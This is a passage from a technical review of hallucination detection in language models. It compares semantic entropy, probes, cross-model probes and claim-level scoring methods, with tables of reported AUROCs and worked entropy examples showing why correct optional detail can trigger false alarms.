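If calibration held perfectly, unanimous answers would almost never be wrong. Tan and colleagues counted how often they are, using their strict definition of a self-consistent error, which requires all fifteen samples to repeat the wrong answer. The models had all had further training to follow instructions. These are the counts for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions:

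| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
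| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Self-consistent errors become more common as models grow to 7 or 8 billion parameters and then decline a little. Other errors decline much faster. Above that size, larger models make fewer errors in total, but sampling can expose a smaller share of them.

The low sampling temperature of 0.5 probably inflates these counts, because it makes a model repeat its most probable answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. But the strict definition makes the counts too low, because an error is counted only if a judge model labels every pair of the sixteen answers as equivalent, and a single mistaken label excludes it.

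Tan and colleagues can only illustrate where such errors come from. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model answered aluminium every time instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears on many web pages. A model asked which phase of the moon occurs when the earth is between the moon and the sun always answered new moon instead of full moon.

They then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. One type, the *probe*, is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise wrong answers from a model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset. The last row is a fifth detector, which Tan and colleagues developed themselves.

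| Detector | On self-consistent errors | On other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, since their entropy is at or near zero. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors do not compare samples and yet also did worse on these errors.

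The overall AUROC is an average over all wrong answers, so it depends on what share of them are self-consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on the others. With 21% of errors self-consistent, the overall figure would be about 0.84. If that share rose to 32%, as in the 70B model, and nothing else changed, the overall figure would fall to 0.79.

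### A second model as a check

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues measured how many of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors another model also made consistently. The share ranged from 5% to 29% depending on the model and dataset, and the highest figure came from a larger model of the same family.

The *cross-model probe* exploits this. A second model reads the question and the answer, and another probe scores the answer from that model's hidden states. The final score is

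score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

where s₁ comes from the probe on the answering model, s₂ from the probe on the second model, and λ sets the balance between them. The second model generates no text, so the check is cheap compared with drawing more samples. Setting λ to 0.5 already worked well. Large second models from another family helped most: on the trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong consistently, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.95.

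The method needs labelled answers for training. Users of closed models could compute only s₂, because s₁ requires hidden states, which they cannot access. The method may also miss a misconception that both models learned from the web.

### Questions that invite misconceptions

Calibration is an average over many questions, so a calibrated model can still be badly miscalibrated on a selected subset. Suppose 90% of a calibrated model's samples agree on each of 100 questions, and the majority answer is wrong on ten of them. On a test built from those ten questions, the model would be 90% confident and always wrong. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common human misconceptions, comes close to such a selection. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect models to behave differently on it.

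Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that semantic entropy was of little use on this benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 on four models (0.58 on Qwen2 7B). Probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same models. The advantage of using the model's internal states disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets covering science, common sense and fact verification, while a classifier based on hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97.

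The comparison on TruthfulQA somewhat overstates how well the probes would work in use. Cho and colleagues fed the models right and wrong answers from the dataset and read the hidden states, but a detector would have to judge answers that the models wrote themselves. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on the three other datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Still, the hidden states evidently contain some information about truth that a model's answers do not reveal, no matter how often one samples them.

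### Consistency or correctness

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) conclude more broadly in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for instance with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen forms led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

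Changing the form of the questions barely affected accuracy but changed many individual answers. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of a set of medical questions right in every form, but its choice varied with the form on about 60% of them. Errors on the medical questions were largely inconsistent, while most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent.

For each model, Ganesh and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They ran the same test on consistent and inconsistent answers. Four detectors and three datasets gave twelve tests of each kind. At the usual cut-off of p < 0.05, the average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in eleven tests, and between right and wrong answers in six.

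So the detectors do track consistency more closely than correctness, but the stronger claim does not hold for SelfCheck, the detector adapted from SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheck passed two of three tests on correctness and two of three on consistency. It separated right from wrong answers on the Wikipedia statements (p = 0.001) and the medical questions (p = 0.003), but narrowly failed to do so on TruthfulQA (p = 0.065), where one would expect trouble. By the same cut-off, it also failed to separate consistent from inconsistent answers on the Wikipedia statements (p = 0.058).

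The tests are coarse. Averaging reduces each model to a pair of numbers, and a p-value does not show how large a gap is or whether the gap would help anyone judge a single answer. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than they measured, and that free-form text is closer than multiple choice to how people use these models. The models they tested are also old, with none later than Llama 3.

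A detector that measures only consistency, not correctness, still finds errors if inconsistent answers are wrong more often than consistent ones, and the calibration experiments show that for many models they are. Ganesh and colleagues are right that this link depends on the model and the questions. A detector without outside information can use the link only where it already exists.

### How reasoning makes errors more alike

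Further training may also make a model's samples more similar to one another. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found is one sign of this. Saha and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards narrows the range of ways a model continues its reasoning.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolates the effect of the reasoning itself. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the model, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. The study used two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random give the same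 answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that give the wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, four with one answer and two with another, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) ≈ 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 with the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 with the larger one. Models get different questions wrong with and without reasoning, which could distort the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. Reasoning still raised C in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. The individual comparisons are noisy, so the evidence is the consistent increase across them.

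Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. As with larger models, a detector has fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors are more likely to repeat across samples.

Turning on reasoning can reverse what a signal indicates. With the smaller model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Anyone who changes the reasoning setting should therefore test the detector again.

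### When one fabrication leads to the next

Errors in a long answer tend to cluster. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In the 8B model's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was unsupported 50% of the time when the previous claim was unsupported and 29% of the time when the previous claim was supported.

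Semantic entropy rose less for these later fabrications. Chakrabarti took 25 samples for the same prompt and used an entailment model to sort them by whether they supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy over these three groups. With the 8B model, the mean was 0.255 for the first unsupported claim and 0.167 for the unsupported claims that followed it without a break. Across the four model sizes, the mean fell by 28% to 34%, and the later claims outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one.

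The proposed explanation is that once a model has written a fabrication, such as a false birthplace, the text that follows builds on it, and the model is no longer uncertain about which birthplace to give. Token-by-token measurements fit this explanation. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at the start of a fabrication, then loses half of that increase within a single token. Its disagreement with a larger model of the same family takes three to five tokens to halve.

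However, semantic entropy may drop simply because of how this version of the measure scores claims that the samples do not mention, rather than because the model is more confident. The 25 samples are fresh answers to the original prompt, so most will not contain the false birthplace or anything that follows from it. If none of the 25 mentions a claim, they all go in the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported it. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant would give the same claim the highest possible score, because it counts each omission as evidence against the claim.

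It is also unclear how much worse detection gets, because Chakrabarti compares the scores of unsupported claims with one another and gives no AUROC for separating them from supported claims. If the entropy of supported claims also drops during an answer, entropy could still rank unsupported claims above supported ones in the later part, and a lower threshold there would catch some of the missed claims.

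### The defence, and evidence from stronger models

Defenders of these methods can reply that no one claimed they would catch repeated errors. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the method detects a subset of hallucinations. Tan and colleagues concede that several earlier papers on comparing samples acknowledged this limitation but did not measure it.

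The reply is fair, but it makes success partly a matter of definition, since a method that looks for change between samples is bound to find many of the errors that change. Builders need to know what share of a model's errors change between samples. Tan and colleagues' counts suggest about 70% for the largest models they tested, on trivia and by a strict definition of repetition. None of the experiments described here included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the evidence on somewhat older frontier models is mixed.

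*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests language models on the American law school admission test. On one official test of 77 questions, it describes the frontier models' few errors as identical in all five samples, although a majority vote corrected two of Claude Opus 4's five errors. Sampling did better on a larger set of 1,037 questions. GPT-5's first answer was right on 97.3% of them and the majority of five answers on 99.0%, so voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors. All five samples agreed on 92.8% of the questions. Flagging the roughly 75 questions on which they disagreed would have caught at least those 18 errors. However, the test measures reasoning more than factual knowledge, and reasoning errors may be more random than false beliefs.

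Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy on hard science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small check with ten samples per question on 48 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. At least eight of Claude Opus 4.7's ten samples agreed on 88% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 58%. At least 14 of the 42 high-agreement answers were therefore wrong, even if every low-agreement answer was wrong too. Althoubi cites the same study's finding that 48% of high-agreement answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 were wrong on this test, but adds that students on a graduate course had submitted those runs without recording the exact model versions.

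Some of this agreement may come from an option's position rather than its content. According to Althoubi's summary, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the options changed places. Shuffling the options between samples would turn this false agreement into visible disagreement without requiring more samples.

High agreement is not a sign of a better model, either. On the GPQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had less agreement than Opus 4.7 but was right slightly more often (on 63% of them), and its agreement correlated more closely with correctness (0.74 against 0.44). These differences are rough because there were only 48 questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different measure, whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing an answer and when later judging one. Among ten frontier models, the more consistent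 ones were more prone to a set of physician-validated medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur, so the finding is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding which answers to flag.

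## Why correct detail can raise the score and cause false alarms

A model can get a high disagreement score without making any mistakes, because its samples may report different true facts. Summaries are especially prone to this because they have to leave out most of their source, and when the source contains more worthwhile facts than will fit, two good summaries will rarely include the same ones. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample gets a low score, because its samples agree.

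### Selection and assertion

Writing a summary involves choosing which points to cover, or *selection*, and choosing what to say about them, or *assertion*. Whether to mention Albert Einstein's year of birth is a matter of selection, while giving it as 1879 is an assertion. Let M be the meaning of a summary and S its selection. Anyone who knows what a summary says also knows which points it covers, so the entropy splits exactly into two terms:

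H(M) = H(S) + H(M | S)

The first term measures how much the samples vary in which points they cover. The second measures how much their claims about those points vary, averaged over the possible selections of points.

Samples can conflict only in the second term, and even there a difference may be harmless because a point can have several right answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If each sample named one of these five professions at random, the entropy would be ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats even though every answer was correct.

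The selection term can be much larger. Suppose a model always calls Einstein a physicist and independently includes each of five true details with probability 0.5: his birth in Ulm, his job at the Swiss patent office, his Nobel Prize, his move to the United States and his death in Princeton. That makes 2⁵ = 32 equally likely summaries, so the entropy is ln 32 ≈ 3.47 nats, all of it from selection. A second model always covers the same points but gives his birth year correctly as 1879 half the time and wrongly as 1878 the other half. Its entropy is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, although half of its summaries contain an error.

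Taking only ten samples narrows the gap, because the entropy then cannot exceed 2.30. The first model, which is always right, would still score 2.12 on average, and the second would score 0.64. Any threshold low enough to flag the disputed date would therefore also flag the first model.

Optional detail can also hide a real error. Suppose the first model starts stating the year of birth in every summary, with 1879 and 1878 equally likely. The true entropy rises by the full 0.69, to 4.16, but the average score from ten samples rises only from 2.12 to 2.21, because the samples already differed so much that one more difference adds little to the score.

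### How two-way entailment separates true statements

"He was born in Ulm in 1879" entails "he was born in Ulm", but the second doesn't entail the first, so semantic entropy puts them in different groups, as it did with the BSkyB dates. If five of ten samples give the year and five leave it out, the score is 0.69, the same as if five gave 1879 and five gave 1878.

Requiring entailment in both directions also keeps all 32 Einstein summaries apart, even though none contradicts another. In 211 of the 496 pairs, one summary contains everything in the other, so entailment holds in only one direction. In the other 285, each summary has a detail that the other lacks, so neither entails the other.

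A looser rule, which lets a text join any group it does not contradict, can instead hide factual disagreement. "He was born in Ulm" is compatible with both "he was born in Ulm in 1879" and "he was born in Ulm in 1878". If the shorter sentence starts a group, both longer ones can join it, and the score no longer reflects the disagreement over the year. Accepting one-way entailment has the same effect, since both longer sentences entail the shorter one.

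Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, each pairing a short answer with a much longer one. The average similarity was only 0.29, on a scale where equivalent answers should score close to 1. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of added detail, but it does not separate the effect of detail from the effect of wording. In their example, the longer answer, "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", has more words than "It is Paris." but adds no fact.

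Hoche and colleagues then trained a replacement model that turns each answer, read together with its question, into an embedding. Training moved the embeddings of right answers to the same question closer together, whatever their length, and moved those of right and wrong answers apart. Grouping answers by these embeddings raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were on trivia, where AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840. Because 0.577 is unusually low for semantic entropy on trivia, the gain may be smaller where the original comparison works better. Still, the replacement improved 120 of 126 results across seven uncertainty scores.

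The replacement is hard to apply to summaries. It treats all right answers to a question as equivalent, which makes sense when the question asks for one fact, but a request for a summary does not ask for a single fact. The training may also make the model more likely to miss errors in extra detail. If an answer names the right capital but adds a wrong population, a judge comparing it with the reference answer "Paris" will probably mark it as right.

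### Absence and contradiction

Splitting a summary into claims avoids comparing whole texts, but a detail that other samples leave out can still look doubtful. Suppose a summary mentions Einstein's job at the patent office, and two of ten samples support the claim while eight leave it out. The entropy is −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50, the same as if those eight had denied that he ever worked there. Putting omissions and contradictions in separate groups does not help, because the samples split two to eight in both cases.

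The table compares the entropy with two simpler scores. The support share is the proportion of all samples that support the claim. The last column gives the same proportion after excluding samples that don't address the claim.

| Ten samples | Entropy | Support share | Support share without silent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 support, 8 silent | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 support, 8 contradict | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
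| 5 support, 5 silent | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 support, 2 silent | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The entropy is highest when half the samples include a detail, and with ten samples, it is the same whether two or eight include it. The support share is higher when eight include it than when two do, but like the entropy, it counts a sample that omits the detail as contradicting it. *IUQ* (2026), a method for long answers, bases its score on the support share, much as SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant does.

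Only the last column separates an optional detail from a disputed one, which is a reason to try leaving out silent samples. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests this on biographies and two other sets of long answers, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Leaving out silent samples lowered the AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset, from a range of 0.77 to 0.84 for the plain support share to a range of 0.59 to 0.66.

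Leaving out silent samples probably fails as a repair because invented details seldom contradict one another. One sample may include an invented prize and the next an invented honorary degree, with neither mentioning the other. The calibration results fit this explanation. On the biographies, the average gap between a claim's score and the actual accuracy of claims with similar scores was 10 to 14 percentage points for the plain support share, and 37 to 42 points when silent samples were left out. Leaving them out can only raise a claim's score, so the larger gap suggests that many false claims scored high because few or no samples contradicted them.

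Variation in selection can therefore be a sign of error, even though it involves no contradiction between samples. A prize mentioned in only one sample out of ten adds to the selection term whether it is real or invented. Separating selection from assertion shows where samples differ, but not which statements are true.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Bouchard and colleagues had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write biographies and descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They compared each claim with ten additional samples and calculated two scores. The entailment score was the average probability that a sample entails the claim, which falls when samples omit it. The non-contradiction score was the average probability that a sample does not contradict the claim, which in principle stays high when samples omit it. The entailment score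 had the higher AUROC for all five models, on both the biographies and the descriptions.

The advantage was less consistent for scores averaged over a whole answer. On the biographies, the entailment score correlated better with the share of correct claims than the scores that measure only contradiction (0.56 to 0.73, against 0.36 to 0.56). On the science and geography texts, all the correlations were weaker, and the contradiction-only scores did better.

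The way Bouchard and colleagues labelled the claims may also favour scores that penalize silence. They used FActScore, which checks each claim against the Wikipedia article on the subject. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people with full internet access check 786 claims from generated biographies, and FActScore's labels matched theirs on only 70%. One reason is that a true fact may appear on a different page. For example, the name of the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is missing from the article on the actor Lanny Flaherty but appears in the article on the film. Most samples probably also omit true details that the article omits. FActScore would label these details as errors, and a score that penalizes silence would get credit for flagging them. The 2024 study also used Google Search to check claims, so this problem should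 affect it less.

### Long sources, requests for detail and vague summaries

The number of ways to select facts grows quickly with the length of the source. If a summary has room for five facts and the model picks any five with equal probability, a source with six facts gives 6 possible selections and an entropy of 1.79 nats. Ten facts give 252 selections and 5.53 nats, and twenty give 15,504 selections and 9.65 nats. Real models favour the more prominent facts, which reduces the entropy. In the Einstein example, including each of the five details with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 would lower the entropy from 3.47 to 1.63 nats.

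Asking for more detail can also raise the entropy if the model responds by adding facts that it includes in only some of its answers. Ten such details, each included half the time, give 6.93 nats, twice as much as five. An open-ended request such as "Tell me about Einstein" leaves the model to choose which facts to include. A request for particular details, such as the date and place of birth, can lower the entropy because it settles that choice in advance. This is why some methods, covered in a later section, turn each claim into a specific question.

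A vague summary, by contrast, can look safe because samples that differ on the details can all support it. If some samples say 1878 and others say 1879, both kinds support a summary that says "in the 1870s". *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* describes this effect in real answers. The average support share was lowest in the middle of an answer, and the study's proposed explanation is that introductions and conclusions contain general statements that recur across samples. In the biographies, these included statements that a person was famous or had made a significant impact. The middle parts covered specific events and achievements, which differed between samples.

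A low score can therefore mean that a summary is reliable or that it contains little information. This matters most when a system uses the score to choose what the reader sees. A system that picks the lowest-scoring of several summaries will tend to choose the vaguest, even if a more informative one is also free of errors.

Removing low-scoring claims also removes true details. Bouchard and colleagues removed the least-supported half of the claims from biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were correct at the start, and about 45 of the 50 that remained were correct. The filter had therefore removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones, so more than half of what it removed was correct by the study's labels. The figures do not show how many of those true claims were optional details and how many had other problems.

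### Extra detail is also wrong more often

Some of these alarms are justified, because models are less accurate when they write longer answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. They split each answer into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google Search. In the biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

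These averages understate how much less reliable the added facts are. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, and gets the facts they share right just as often, then about 10.5% of the added facts are wrong, compared with 5.5% of the facts in the short version. For the descriptions, the same calculation gives 3.4% and 1.9%. On this rough estimate, an added fact is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as one in the short version.

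Accuracy also drops within a single answer. In one experiment on the biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 90.8% in later sentences.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that early errors cause later ones. They changed a correct first sentence to a false one, for example by altering a date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of the rest of the text rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. Errors in neighbouring facts had a weak correlation of about 0.1, and errors in facts further apart were not significantly correlated. Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3 8B imply a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbours, so its strength may depend on the model.

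Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation, that the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. They had the model write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section stayed close to 92.5% accurate however long the early-life section was.

The evidence favoured the third explanation, that the model runs out of the facts it recalls most reliably. 400-word answers on a single topic were less accurate than 400-word answers divided between two topics. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The differences for the other pairs of topics were similar in size. All these experiments used GPT-4o, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

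If a model tends to start with the facts it is most likely to get right, the details that appear in only some samples will often be ones it is more likely to get wrong. That would explain why treating a claim's absence from other samples as evidence against it improves detection. But a detector that flagged facts merely because they were added would still be wrong most of the time, since by the estimate above, about 90% of the facts added to the biographies and nearly 97% of those added to the descriptions were true.

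The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones. If 35% of the model's claims are false, about 59% of the alarms are correct. If only 5% are false, the detector ranks claims just as well, but only about 12% of its alarms are correct.

### What experiments have and have not tested

A direct test would add true details to a model's outputs, leave the errors unchanged and measure how the score changes. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on reasoning. They asked Gemma 4 to answer 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers. They then inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of increasing length, up to 20,000, into the reasoning before the answer. At every length they checked that the same answer was still the model's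 most probable continuation, so any change in a score came from the inserted counting.

The effect depended on how a score combined its values for each token. Scores that add the values rose with length, because each number in the counting sequence added a little uncertainty. Scores that average them moved towards the value for this highly predictable sequence. A score that uses only the first token hardly changed.

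Braun and colleagues left semantic entropy and another sampling-based score out of this test because both need newly sampled answers, and the test kept the answer fixed. The questions were also so easy that most sets of samples had only one meaning. The experiment therefore shows that length alone can change some uncertainty scores, but not how true detail affects scores that compare samples. Unlike true detail, counting sequences also add no facts that other samples could omit.

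The argument that correct detail causes false alarms in summaries therefore rests mainly on the definitions of the scores, from which the 3.47 nats for the Einstein summaries and the 0.50 for a detail found in two of ten samples were derived. Experiments show that entailment models often separate correct short answers of different lengths, and Farquhar and colleagues saw regenerated biography sentences cover different parts of a person's life. But no published work seems to measure how much of the disagreement between real summaries comes from differences in which facts they include, or how many false alarms those differences cause.

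A builder could run the missing test on existing sampled summaries if someone has already checked every claim in them. The builder would insert true sentences from the source into some of the summaries at random, leave every error in place and recompute the scores. If the scores rise and the AUROC falls as more sentences are inserted, the detector is reacting to which details each summary includes.

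## How to score a long text claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues extend semantic entropy to long texts by turning each claim into questions, having the model answer each question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. They use questions because two summaries of Einstein's life can differ just by covering different facts, while all answers to "In what year was Einstein born?" cover the same one.

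### From claims to questions

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, each written as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The prompt includes the text before the claim and asks for three questions with short answers. It rules out yes-or-no questions and tells the model not to use the claim's specific facts. Farquhar and colleagues run it twice, which gives six questions per claim.
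3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt contains the original request and the text before the claim, but not the claim itself.
4. An entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and the detector computes the entropy of the groups.
5. The average entropy over a claim's questions is the claim's score.

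Two texts share a group if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This is looser than the usual rule, which requires each text to entail the other. Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule because their entailment model, DeBERTa, misses some equivalences. The looser rule also suits the task because a claim can include details that a correct short answer omits. "Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879" entails the short answer "1879", but the answer doesn't entail the claim because it doesn't mention Ulm, so the usual rule would separate them.

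GPT-4 often declined to answer, so refusals need a separate rule. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the highest possible entropy.

Including the original claim among the answers ties the score only loosely to what the text says. Suppose the text gives Einstein's birth year as 1878 and all three fresh answers say 1879. The split is three to one, so the entropy is 0.56. It would also be 0.56 if two of the three fresh answers agreed with the text. If ten fresh answers all said 1879, the entropy would fall to 0.30, even though the evidence against the claim would be stronger. A builder can avoid this by also recording the share of fresh answers that match the claim.

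### A rare detail and a doubtful date

When the claim about Einstein's job at the patent office was compared with ten whole summaries, its entropy was 0.50 because only two of them mentioned the job. If the model is instead asked where Einstein worked in 1905 and answers "the Swiss patent office" all ten times, the entropy is 0.

Suppose the summary also gives the year Einstein became a Swiss citizen. Asked for that year, the model answers 1901 five times, 1900 three times and 1902 twice. The entropy is

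H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

If the summary says 1901, adding it as an eleventh answer lowers the score only to 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the date but not the job. Since 1901 is correct, the flag would be a false alarm, though it would reflect real uncertainty about the date.

### The biography experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They picked people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, and a manual check found 45 of them wrong.

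Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two simpler methods. The first was to ask GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The second, a version of P(True), was to show GPT-4 the regenerated answers and ask ten times whether the original answer was true. When up to 20% of the claims were discarded, the remaining claims were also most accurate with semantic entropy, but P(True) was slightly ahead when more were discarded.

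With 45 wrong claims and 105 right ones, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, and more if errors cluster within biographies. A larger test comes from Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, who used question-based semantic entropy as a baseline for their own method. They collected 7,407 claims about people and other Wikipedia subjects from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which worked without web access. About a quarter of the claims were wrong. These are the AUROCs:

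| Score | DeepSeek, biographies | DeepSeek, obscure subjects | Gemini, biographies | Gemini, obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples supporting the claim | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Question-based semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The method of 2024 therefore still worked well on models released in 2025, in the hands of researchers who were trying to beat it.

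### Checking claims against whole samples

SeSE scores claims without using questions. It samples ten long answers at temperature 1 and extracts claims from an eleventh, generated by the same model at temperature 0. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each of the ten answers supports each claim, and SeSE builds a graph that links each claim to the answers that support it.

SeSE next sorts the points of the graph into a tree of nested groups. It searches for the tree with the lowest *structural entropy*, which is the number of bits needed to describe a random walk along the links using that tree. A claim's score is the sum of the contributions from the groups on the path from the top of the tree down to the claim. Poorly connected claims are supposed to score higher than those in the densely linked core.

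Anyone rebuilding SeSE should check that its scores rank claims in the intended order. In the simplest tree, with one level, a claim with d links in a graph of E links contributes −(d/2E) log₂(d/2E). With 100 links in total, a claim that all ten answers support scores 0.22 and a claim that only two support scores 0.07, which is the reverse of the intended order. Deeper trees add further terms, but the published formula does not guarantee that these terms correct the order.

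The table also probably overstates SeSE's advantage over the support share. Both scores are based on judgments of whether an answer supports a claim, yet SeSE's AUROC is about 0.2 higher. In the *Atomic Calibration* study, the plain support share reached 0.77 to 0.84. SeSE's lead of 0.01 to 0.06 over question-based entropy is a more informative comparison.

The labels may also favour SeSE. One claim in its data is that Danny Faure focused on economic reforms as president of Seychelles. The annotators marked it false because Wikipedia clearly records such reforms only from his time as finance minister. The claim is vague, and unsupported rather than plainly wrong. A score based on missing support is well suited to flagging such claims.

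### Ignoring absence

A simpler remedy for optional detail is to compare claims with whole samples but count only contradictions. It did badly on claims from biographies, as the previous section showed, and it does no better on whole sentences. Bouchard and colleagues scored sentences from five models in three ways:

| Score | Range of AUROC over five models |
|---|---|
| Entailment by other samples | 0.56–0.67 |
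| No contradiction by other samples | 0.55–0.66 |
| Semantic entropy of answers to questions | 0.55–0.63 |

The contradiction-only score was slightly worse than the entailment score for every model. The questions gave no advantage here either, which suggests they don't help everywhere, possibly because a sentence often contains several facts and a question about one does not test the others. All three scores were low, which suggests that sentences are too large a unit to score.

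### Interrogating the model

*IUQ* combines the support share with questions about each claim. It samples five long answers and splits them into claims, and a model writes up to three questions per claim. The model then answers each question three times in a separate session, without seeing the original text. It estimates, as a percentage, how much the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it.

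The study's example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and designer of racing cars. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of him as an Irish architect with a firm, a tower and two awards. Three of five samples supported the claim that he was an architect because they made the same mistake. When asked separately for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated these answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory to the claim, so the claim's "faithfulness" was 1 − 2.5/3 ≈ 0.17.

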